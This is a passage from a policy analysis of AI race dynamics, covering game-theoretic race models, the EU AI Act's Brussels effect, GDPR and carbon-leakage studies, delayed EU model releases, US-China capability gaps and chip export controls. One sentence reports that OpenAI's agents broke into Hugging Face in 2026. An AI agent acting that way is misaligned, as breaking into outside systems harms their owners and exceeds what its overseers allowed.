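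- The few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over everyone else at home, which could end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint to racing and races only if it expects the other to. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table has those last two payoffs the wrong way round, but the text makes the intended game clear.) If p is the chance that the other country holds back, a country should hold back too when

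10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p), or p > 1/9

So a country needs only about 11% confidence that its rival is holding back, and inspections to confirm this could be far from perfect. But the low figure depends on the assumption that mutual restraint is worth 10. If it were worth only 3, the country would need more than 50% confidence.

This reply is strongest against people who expect superintelligence to decide who rules the world, because they can't easily claim that something so powerful against other countries would be harmless at home. The reply is weaker if being first brings a large but not decisive advantage, such as most of the profits for several years. A government might then have good reason to want its companies to win, and a rival would have little reason to start a war over it.

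Katzke and Futerman's argument is also for restraint by both sides. It doesn't justify one country stopping alone, because in a trust dilemma a country that is sure its rival will race should race too. But the AI Act and Order 14409 don't stop anyone from developing AI. A country can require its developers to test and secure their models and still stay ahead, as long as the requirements delay them by less than its lead.

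### A leader that holds back alone

Roussel and colleagues found conditions in which the leading country gains by holding back even though its rival doesn't. Each state in their model either races, with a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses and makes its AI completely safe. A state that pauses can still win, so this "pause" is closer to a very strict safety rule than to a halt. The state with the better combination of capability and speed is more likely to win.

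The formulas in their appendix give a concrete case. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, chance plays a fairly small part and the winner takes everything. If both race, the leader wins 88% of the time and the risk of disaster is 15%. If only the leader pauses, it still wins 62% of the time. A disaster then happens only if the other state wins and its AI fails:

0.38 × 0.15 ≈ 0.057

If the leader pauses while the laggard keeps racing, the risk of disaster falls from 15% to about 6%. The leader prefers to pause if it considers a disaster more than about 1.35 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard keeps racing against a paused leader until its own ratio reaches about 3.6, so if both sides' ratios are between 1.35 and 3.6, only the leader pauses. For evenly matched states, pausing alone makes sense only once the ratio reaches about 8.9. One-sided restraint is therefore much easier to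 justify for a country with a clear lead.

In the worked example, a strict rule in one country pushed the risk to 99%, while here the leader's pause cuts it by more than half. The results differ because the leader here can still win, and because a foreign winner would be less careless. B's leader had a domestic rival right behind it and dropped almost all precautions, whereas the laggard here never goes above 15% risk. If China's developers are about as careful as American ones, an American rule that slows developers somewhat is much less dangerous than the worked example suggests.

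The 15% is an estimate based on surveys of AI researchers' opinions. The study is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence. None of this affects the algebra, but any doubt about the 15% also applies to the estimated benefit of the pause.

### Frustrated laggards and the value of secrecy

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models a race between two states that learn about the technology as they compete. Each state can use the technology now or wait to understand it better. It can also choose between a weaker version that it understands well and a stronger one that is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk.

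Narrowing the gap between the states can raise or lower the risk, depending on how hostile they are and how capable the laggard is. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to win by gambling on a technology it barely understands, the laggard waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it takes that gamble. Catching up then makes it more cautious, because it can compete with a safer version.

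A rule that slows only the leader narrows the gap, which could make the race safer or more dangerous. Export controls that widen the gap could also do either. They may leave the laggard so far behind that it gives up, or just far enough behind that it takes desperate risks. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results to justify helping one side catch up or pull ahead. They suggest that reducing hostility may work better, since more hostility never lowers the risk in their model.

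They also found that safety research can backfire. In one low-hostility example, both states always use their strongest version if it has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster per attempt. Above about 20%, they can settle on a safer pattern in which neither does. Research that cuts the danger from 21% to 16% could therefore lead them to take more risk overall, though research that makes the technology very safe still helps. A rule that forbids the dangerous version avoids this problem for the states it binds.

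Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also modelled how rivals' knowledge of each other's capabilities affects risk. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that find they are far apart compete less, while those that find they are close cut safety drastically. On balance, the risk is lower when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, except in very decisive races, where a small performance advantage makes victory much more likely. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins, which makes the race as decisive as possible and may explain why they mostly found that knowing rivals' capabilities raises the risk.

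Disclosure rules affect how much developers know about their competitors. The EU's Code requires developers to send the AI Office detailed reports on their models and plans. These reports are confidential, so competitors learn little from them. Competitors would learn much more if a law made developers publish exactly how capable their unreleased AI models are. Going by the formal models, such a law might calm a race with a clear leader or speed up a close one.

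### Which assumptions matter most

The assumption of a single winner makes racing look both more tempting and easier to control. Several companies now sell models of similar quality, and a country that comes second can still use AI throughout its economy. Abraham and colleagues point out that a follower might even benefit from the leader's work, which would weaken the case for rushing. On the other hand, the loser may go on to build its own system, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. If two developers each release a system with an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the combined risk is

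1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

In that case, a safe American winner would protect the world only until a careless competitor finished too. This weakens both the argument for rushing to win and the argument for regulating only one side.

Most of the models also assume that greater safety always slows development. In the worked example, each unit of safety reduces capability by a full unit. If it reduced capability by only half a unit, A's leader could adopt a safety level of up to 0.10 and still win with no rule. Under the floor of 0.40, which previously led to B winning, A's second team could score at most 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. A's leader would then win with a safety level of 0.50, and the risk would fall from 90% without the rule to 50%.

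Some precautions may take less time than that or even save time. Abraham and colleagues suggest that hasty development could cause minor accidents and a public backlash that slows progress. This fits OpenAI's experience in 2026, when it paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Better containment would have taken time too, but perhaps less. Other precautions clearly delay release, such as the 20 business days the Code suggests for testing, at least when a developer has nothing else left to do.

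The basic model also fixes each team's capability from the start, so it can't represent the difference between a delay and a slower pace. A country with a 12-month lead that delayed every release by a month would keep a lead of 11 months. If it slowed its research by 10% instead, it would lose 1.2 months every year, and the lead would be gone in ten years. The lead could disappear sooner if developers use their best models to build the next ones, because slower progress now would also slow later research.

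Finally, these simple models leave out copying between rivals. Katzke and Futerman argue that espionage could let a rival close much of the gap cheaply, and note that even the Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union. If B's teams mostly copy A's work a few months later, slowing A down slows B down too. A therefore loses less of its lead by being careful and gains less by racing.

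When rivals copy the leader's work, a government can also make developers safer without giving up the lead by improving security against theft. Suppose better security reduced the capabilities of both of B's teams by 0.10, to 0.60 and 0.59, with everything else as in the worked example. A floor of 0.35 would then let A's leader adopt a safety level of 0.40, and the risk would fall to 60%, compared with 70% at best before. Stafford and Trager (2022) found in *The IAEA Solution* that sharing can also help, because a leader can sometimes persuade a laggard not to pursue a dangerous technology by offering it other discoveries. When the rewards of being ahead are high, this works only for some sizes of gap between the two.

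## Studies of earlier regulation: when strict rules spread and when activity moves away

In the simplest race models, a national minimum safety standard binds the country's own developers and changes no rules abroad. Real companies can also follow the strict rule everywhere to avoid keeping two versions of a product, or move the regulated activity to a place with laxer rules. EU data protection law and the EU carbon market are old enough for economists to have looked for these effects, although neither regulates anything much like a frontier model.

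### Companies that comply everywhere and governments that copy

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 paper and expanded on the idea in a 2020 book. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applies her ideas to the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. It distinguishes between companies applying EU rules to products they sell elsewhere, when no law requires it, and other governments passing laws like the EU's.

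The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, has influenced both company practices and laws outside Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a count in which 58% of popular websites let American visitors delete their data and take a copy elsewhere, rights the GDPR gives Europeans. By 2022, six countries, including Japan and Argentina, had adopted similar rules.

A law can spread to other countries and still have little effect. More than a dozen countries adopted versions of the EU's 1985 directive on product liability, which had led to few significant lawsuits even in Europe.

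When companies voluntarily follow a European rule in other markets, the rule reaches only companies that sell in Europe. If another country copies the rule into its own law, that law can also bind developers that serve only their home market, so copying matters more for a race in which some competitors don't need European customers.

### Bradford's conditions, applied to frontier models

Bradford expects companies to apply EU rules worldwide when the EU market is large, the regulator is capable, the rules are stricter than elsewhere, customers can't easily escape them, and varying the product by region is expensive.

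Europe is a large market for AI, though not a dominant one. An industry estimate put European spending at about $17 billion of the $85 billion spent worldwide in 2021, or 20%. That figure includes some countries outside the EU, but Siegmann and Anderljung concluded that the EU's share was unlikely to be below 15%. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion that earned 15% of it in the EU would give up €3 billion a year by leaving. A compliance team of 200 people at €300,000 each would cost €60 million a year, or 2% of the lost revenue. Leaving would make sense only if the rules also forced the developer to delay or weaken its products elsewhere.

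The EU's regulatory capacity is more doubtful. The Commission now has the power, on paper, to punish companies, but it also needs the expertise to write workable rules and check compliance. The high-risk rules were postponed partly because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready in time, according to the law firm Cooley. Access to models has been a problem too. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported in May 2026 that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting access, while Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it. OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being pressed. By September the EU had access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The Commission's power to demand access,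 which began in August, should shorten such delays.

The AI Act is stricter than American law in most respects that matter to a frontier developer, including outside evaluation and the size of fines. But California's law covers internal use more clearly, so a company can't satisfy every regulator just by following the EU's rules. A developer that already did everything in the Code of Practice would also have no new practice to spread to other countries. Siegmann and Anderljung expected some of the strongest effects from the rules for high-risk systems, such as software for managing workers. The EU has postponed those rules, so nobody can test that prediction yet.

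Most European customers can't avoid the Act by buying abroad. People don't move to another country to get better AI, and using a system that runs on an American server doesn't help, because the Act also covers AI systems whose outputs people use in the EU, as Cooley notes. It is easier to download an open-weight model from a developer that ignores the Act, and this becomes more attractive as open-weight models improve.

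The cost of varying the product is the hardest condition to judge. In simplified form, Siegmann and Anderljung's rule is that a company that stays in Europe will offer its EU version everywhere if

lost sales outside the EU + cost of complying there < cost of keeping a second version

The cost of offering two versions of a product depends on how early in production they have to split. If a rule required different training data, a developer would have to train a second model, which could cost hundreds of millions of euros for a frontier system. The developer would probably sell the compliant model everywhere unless customers elsewhere strongly preferred the other one. If a rule requires only a notice that the user is talking to a machine, the developer can show it only to users in Europe. Tesla similarly cut back some functions of its driver-assistance system in Europe through a software update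 and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

Few of the Code's safety duties require a different model for Europe. Security against theft is nearly impossible to limit to Europe, because a thief who steals the parameters in California gets the same model that Europeans use. Tests of whether a model can help build a weapon also give results that apply everywhere. But a developer can easily choose different launch dates for different regions. If testing for the EU takes an extra month, the developer could launch in the United States first and finish the tests before the European release. Americans would then spend a month using a model that hadn't yet met the European standard.

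A shorter wait for Europeans could therefore mean that a company met the EU standard before launching anywhere, that the standard required little extra, or that the company ignored it.

### What the data protection law changed

The best-known estimate of the GDPR's costs comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, Janßen and colleagues estimated that in the long run the law reduced both app use and consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay, by about a third.

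The study has a serious weakness. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that it had no control group of similar apps that the law didn't affect, and that it probably overestimated how many apps the law drove out. If Google had cleared abandoned apps from its store in the same months, for example, those removals would look like an effect of the GDPR in a before-and-after comparison. The lack of a control group could also distort the estimate for new apps.

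Research on venture capital has a better design. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, compared young technology companies in the EU with those in the United States and the rest of the world, before and after the GDPR. A worldwide fall in investment would affect both groups, so it would not be mistaken for an effect of the law. They found that EU companies got fewer deals and less money after the law took effect in 2018, and that its adoption two years earlier had a much smaller effect. The declines were largest for new companies, companies that depended on data and companies that sold to consumers.

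The size of the effect is less certain. AdExchanger, a trade publication, reported a 36% relative fall in investment. A press release about an earlier version, carried by PR Newswire, gave a 26.1% fall in the number of monthly deals and a 33.8% fall in the average amount per deal. If both falls applied to the same companies, they would leave

0.739 × 0.662 ≈ 0.49

of the original investment, which is a fall of about half.

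When investment moves from one region to another, the difference between their totals changes by twice the amount moved. Suppose EU and American companies each raise €100 million, and the law then leads investors to move €10 million from Europe to America. The EU total falls by 10% to €90 million, but the American total rises to €110 million, so the gap is €20 million. The gap may matter more in a race, because a competitor has gained what Europe lost.

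Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) later found, in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, that established American investors became less likely to lead a group of investors in an EU company or to invest in one alone. A lead investor usually does the most to assess a company and organise its financing, so the finding suggests that Europe lost not only money but also help that other investors may find hard to replace.

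These findings all concern cost and competition. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the app study, provides the main evidence of protection, which is that European apps became less intrusive. The rights that many websites extended to Americans are protective too. None of the studies estimates the value of privacy in a way that allows comparison with the lost apps, so they can't show whether the law did more good than harm. The benefits they measure are also limited to privacy, which a law can protect very well without making a dangerous technology safer.

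The costs fell most clearly on small and new companies. In a PwC survey that Siegmann and Anderljung cite, 68% of American companies expected to spend between $1 million and $10 million on GDPR compliance. That expense would be minor for a frontier developer but could put a start-up out of business. The GDPR studies are therefore a better guide to how the AI Act might affect a new European challenger than to whether it would slow Google or OpenAI. However, interviews with German start-ups whose business depended on personal data were inconclusive about whether the law had hurt innovation.

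### Did the carbon price drive factories away?

Since 2005, power stations and large factories in the EU have had to hand over an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Industry has long warned that production would move to countries with no such charge, the original example of leakage, so that Europe would lose jobs and the world would emit as much as before.

*Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the EU carbon market pushed emissions abroad. Such shifts should be easiest to find in multinationals, because they can move production to plants they already have in other countries. The study compared the regional emissions of 1,122 companies, 261 of which the carbon market covered, and found no evidence that emissions had moved out of Europe, even among energy-intensive companies or to countries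 with lax climate policies.

Investment could move before emissions do, as companies build their next plants abroad. A study of German multinationals tested this using the central bank's confidential records of foreign investment. For the vast majority of the regulated companies, the carbon market did not increase investment outside the EU, according to Clean Energy Wire. The effect was particularly small in energy-intensive industries. Nicolas Koch, one of the researchers, called that plausible because plants in these industries are expensive to build and therefore expensive to move.

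But Dechezleprêtre and colleagues used data from 2007 to 2014, when the carbon price was low, usually less than €20 a tonne, and the EU gave much of heavy industry free allowances. They concluded only that modest differences in carbon prices don't cause leakage, and a much higher price might still cause it.

The EU's answer for a higher price is a carbon border charge, formally the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. It applies to imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity from 1 January 2026. Importers have to buy certificates for the emissions from making the goods, at a price tied to the EU's carbon market, and can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad. Suppose making a tonne of imported steel emitted two tonnes of carbon dioxide, the EU price is €80 and the steelmaker has already paid €10 per tonne of emissions at home. The importer owes

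2 × (€80 − €10) = €140

For now, the EU reduces this carbon charge on imported steel because it still gives its own steelmakers some free allowances, which it plans to phase out by 2034. After that, a steelmaker would not lower its carbon costs on sales to Europe by moving to a country without a carbon price.

The charge doesn't help a European steelmaker that sells in Brazil, where it competes with steel made without any carbon cost. The AI Act already works a little like a border charge, because it places equal duties on foreign and European developers that sell in the EU. It also has a similar weakness, since it doesn't cover a developer that sells only in Brazil.

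### Moving a model

Steel plants and data centres are both hard to move, since the largest cost billions and need a great deal of power. The work inside a data centre is much easier to move. A developer can book its next training run in another country and copy a finished model there in hours or days. Customers may not notice the change, whereas steel is heavy and costs money to transport.

On that basis, we would expect more leakage in AI than in steel. But the AI Act removes most of the reason to move, because its duties for models depend on where the developer sells the model. A company that sells a model in Germany has the same duties whether it trains the model in Texas or Bavaria. Most frontier training also already happens outside the EU.

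The developer can avoid the Act only by withholding the model from Europe or delaying its release there. No frontier developer is publicly known to have left the EU market, or moved its training out of the EU, because of the Act. This may be partly because the Commission gained the power to fine companies only in August 2026, so companies have had little time to decide that the rules are intolerable.

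The risk of relocation would be greater if the EU regulated research itself. Siegmann and Anderljung warned that rules on research and development, whether or not a product reached the market, would probably push research out of Europe and take skilled people with it. This risk complicates any attempt to fix the Act's gap on internal use. A duty to contain dangerous models during tests would protect people before release, but if it applied only to tests inside the EU, a company could run them elsewhere. The EU could avoid this by requiring developers to show, before selling a model in Europe, how they had contained it during tests, wherever those took place.

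### Models that reached Europe late

The most systematic count of delayed releases is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases across the two markets mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

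The main legal obstacle was data protection, especially doubt over whether companies could train on personal data. Image, audio and video models faced more difficulty than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. The Act's duties for models applied for only the last ten months of the period, and nobody could yet enforce them.

Meta had the highest rate, with about 26% of its releases late or absent in the EU. It told Axios in July 2024 that it would keep its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Its complaint was about how the GDPR applies to training on Europeans' data. In April 2025 it released Llama 4 everywhere except Europe, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. The same article reports that Meta's chatbots for WhatsApp, Messenger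 and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after the United States, and that Google's AI summaries of search results came nine months late and to only eight member states. Despite the article's title, all of these products were late before the AI Act's duties for models began in August 2025.

Apple blamed another law, the Digital Markets Act, for delaying its Apple Intelligence features. That law makes the largest technology companies open some of their products to competitors. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) found the link between the law and the delay unclear and suggested that Apple might have strategic reasons. Companies have an interest in blaming a law they want to weaken, and GovAI relied on public sources, so its figure for regulatory delays may be somewhat high.

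The UK has broadly the same data protection rules as the EU, so comparing the two helps to separate the effects of the law from the effects of how officials apply it. The EU had more delays, which GovAI attributes to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance. Arnal makes a similar argument about Meta in *AI at Risk in the EU*. British officials decided quickly that the company could train its models on data from its own users, while the EU's system produced contradictory interpretations in different member states. If these explanations are right, the EU could have avoided some of the delay by giving clear answers sooner, without weakening the law. The AI Act may do better here, because the AI Office alone enforces its rules for general-purpose models.

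Only one of the delays kept Europeans waiting for a version of the model that ranked highest on a capability index by the research group Epoch AI. The web app for that model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, came 71 days late in 2024, though European software developers could build on the model from the first day. Delays have also become rarer, and GovAI found none in the first five months of 2026 for any model released to the public.

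That last figure leaves out models that companies gave only to selected partners, including Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber. The companies' own caution and, since June, the US government have limited European access to these models, which might matter most for safety. The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from Europeans has so far done more than European law to keep the most capable models out of Europe. The order led the Commission to call for more "technological sovereignty", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

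*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that GovAI author John Lidiard wants policymakers to take account of delays when they design AI rules. That is sensible, but Europeans are better off waiting if a company uses the time to fix a dangerous fault. Waiting for a lawyer's opinion on old social media posts, however, does nothing to prevent a cyberattack.

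### Do European safety practices apply worldwide?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had published safety frameworks before the Code of Practice existed, and the Code's drafters borrowed much of the frameworks' structure. The frameworks aren't limited to European customers, which looks like a Brussels effect, but the influence may have run mostly from the companies to Brussels.

A better sign of European influence would be a safeguard that a company added for the Code and then applied to users everywhere. Google DeepMind may have provided an example when it added harmful manipulation to its framework, though it may have had other reasons. Outsiders can see few other cases, and the AI Office, which sees companies' confidential reports, hasn't published any.

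Some benefits cross borders whatever the company intends. Americans can read a training summary that a developer publishes for the EU. If an outside evaluator finds a fault during European testing, that fault affects American users too, and a company that fixed it only for Europeans would risk a scandal. But incident reports go to the AI Office in confidence, so American officials may never see them.

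The effect on Chinese developers is probably weaker. Siegmann and Anderljung expected in 2022 that China's leading technology companies would rarely adopt EU practices at home, because most operated only in China or already had separate products for foreign markets. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have since gained users worldwide, but none of the best-known Chinese developers has signed the Code.

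### Laws that resemble the AI Act

Siegmann and Anderljung describe several ways a government might come to copy an EU law. It may regard the law as a good template, or the EU may promote its approach in international bodies and trade talks. Companies that follow EU rules may also lobby for the same rules at home, so that local competitors have the same costs. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one EU law that had clearly spread through such lobbying, a scheme for auditing companies' environmental management.

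South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 and in effect since January 2026, most clearly resembles the EU AI Act. It places extra duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and hiring, much like the EU's high-risk category, requires labels on AI-generated content and makes large foreign companies appoint a local representative. It also sets safety duties for models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. South Korea took much of the EU's structure but made the penalties much weaker. The maximum fine is 30 million won, which is less than €20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

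California's SB 53 is harder to classify. Its main duties resemble the Code's, but its compute threshold matches the one in Biden's executive order, and it draws on a report by experts whom California's governor had appointed. The Code appeared in July 2025 and the governor signed SB 53 that September, so the two took shape at about the same time. Both probably derive from the voluntary frameworks that companies had already written.

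Colorado's 2024 law, which the state has since replaced with a weaker one, was closer to the EU's text, with duties for "high-risk" AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Siegmann and Anderljung expected EU ideas to spread to some US states but thought they were much less likely to reach federal law. Their forecast has held up fairly well, though they didn't foresee that the federal government would try to reverse the spread.

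Lobbying by companies that already comply supports the theory only partly at best. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 before it passed fits the theory, but Meta's chief executive and Musk, whose companies also sell in Europe, lobbied Trump in May 2026 against even a voluntary review.

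## Measurements of the US-China gap, chip export controls and China's own rules

The further ahead American developers are, the longer they can spend on safety before a Chinese rival overtakes them. By most careful measurements in 2026, the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind the best American ones. The known delays from US and EU safety rules are much shorter, at a few weeks each.

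### How far behind, and at what

Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's capability index has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. That comparison is a rough guide to the gap between the countries, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese and most of the best closed ones are American.

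Government testers have examined individual Chinese models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber skills, software, science, reasoning and mathematics. A second CAISI (2026) evaluation covered GLM-5.2, from the Beijing developer Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured both models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate for the newer GLM-5.3.

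| Measurement | What it compares | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, general ability | About 6 |
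| UK AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 |

Public rankings have sometimes made the gap look much smaller. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages on Arena, a site where users choose the better of two models' answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline on that launch. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in July on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but had dropped to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models.

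The same article cites a Stanford University report as saying that China appears to be erasing the American lead this year. Stanford's AI Index has relied on Arena votes for this comparison. The 2025 edition put the best American model only 1.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. Top models then had Arena ratings of around 1,400, so the gap was about 24 points. With that gap, users would prefer the American model's answer about 53% of the time. This result reflects performance on everyday questions, which many models now answer well, more than on the hardest tasks.

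Kimi K3 was much further behind on dangerous tasks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether it could exploit 41 real software flaws. The best American models ran their own code on the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

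The gap may have widened since. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, though Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in ways that slightly hurt Chinese models. The article projected that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

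### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's published results for V4 Pro put it level with American models about two months old. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, included some private ones and found a gap of eight months. On a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a software test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models* suggests that such tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

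Part of the gap on private tests could be artificial, because outsiders often run Chinese models through hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the developer's own. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro itself, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check the set-up. Another reason for doubt is that CAISI works for a government that wants to show an American lead, but British testers, with less at stake, found similar gaps in hacking.

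Epoch AI's four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Its researchers repeatedly recalculate the index from random resamples of the test results, and they count an open model as level with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the gap grows to six months. Epoch AI also warns that its figure may understate the gap because American companies don't always release their most capable models.

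"Months behind" is how long ago the leader released an equivalent model, and it doesn't predict how long the follower will need to reach the current leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with a GPT model released 3.4 months earlier, but Fable 5 was already at 60.

A gap of a few months can also be a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, each 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800:

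10^((1,260 − 800) / 400) ≈ 14

If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93% of the time.

China can be far behind in computing power and still only months behind in results. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5. Its more speculative estimates are 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4. All three models have nearly the same score on Epoch's index, though Kimi K2.5 came out about six months after the other two. By these estimates, Moonshot got a similar result with about an eleventh of the computing used for GPT-5 and an eighty-sixth of that used for Grok 4. A follower can make up for having less computing power by using better methods and published research, and may also copy from the leader's model.

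Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are among the Chinese models closest to the frontier, were each trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. They therefore fall below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and California's compute threshold, which is ten times higher. The EU's strictest obligations would apply to them only if the Commission designated them individually.

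### Setting the delays beside the lead

Order 14409 allows up to 30 days of government access, and the US controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Nobody has measured how long the AI Act delays developers, and GovAI found no strong evidence that it had delayed any release up to May 2026. Without a measurement, the best proxy is the 20 business days (about 28 calendar days) that the Code suggests for testing.

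| Possible delay | Days | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension like the one in June | 18 | 15% | 7% |
| Testing under the EU's Code | 28 | 23% | 12% |
| Full review under Order 14409 | 30 | 25% | 12% |
| All three, one after another | 76 | 62% | 31% |

The last row is close to a worst case, because a developer could run the tests for Europe while the US government examined the same model, and many developers would have done much of that testing anyway. The total would grow if more governments demanded their own reviews and each waited for the previous review to finish. Governments could prevent most of that growth by accepting each other's results.

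The table also assumes that each day of delay in release shortens the development lead by a day. The loss is usually smaller, because researchers can train the next model while testers examine the last one. Suppose a company releases five models in a row, each after a 30-day review. If development continues during the reviews, the fifth model comes out 30 days late, like the first. If the company waits for each review to end before starting the next model, the fifth comes out 150 days late, which is longer than a four-month lead.

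Most large developers overlap their projects, so they are closer to the first case. Lost revenue and busy safety staff can still slightly delay the next model, and this would affect companies with little money first.

However, a release delay reduces the lead that outsiders can see. Fable 5 returned to the market 15 days before Kimi K3 came out. If the suspension had lasted until then, Kimi K3 would have been second among the models the public could use, though that alone would not have set back Anthropic's research.

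Delaying the release of American models may also slow Chinese developers. On 8 September the FBI and two other US agencies said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models through distillation, according to The Korea Times. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar accusation against Moonshot, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes as consistent with Moonshot's weak results in hacking. Several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation. If the accusation is even partly right, holding back an American model for a month also delays the copy, because a Chinese company can't start copying the model until customers can use it.

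None of this applies to rules that slow research itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that in practice officials always want a larger one. Her concern is reasonable, because a condition that no lead can satisfy would always rule out slowing down. But the measurements do support some caution, since a six-month lead is long enough for a month of testing but far too short for a two-year pause.

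### Chip controls since October 2022

Chip export controls are the main American measure meant to slow Chinese developers. They have changed repeatedly, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips to fit under the limits:

- October 2022: The Commerce Department requires licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responds with the A800 and H800, which have slower connections between chips.
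- October 2023: New limits cover those two chips as well. Nvidia then designs the much weaker H20 for China.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which would limit chip sales to most of the world. Nobody ever enforces it.
- April to August 2025: Trump's officials block the H20, then allow it again. Nvidia agrees to give the government 15% of the revenue.
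- December 2025: Trump says approved Chinese customers may buy the H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. Commerce adopts case-by-case licensing the following month.
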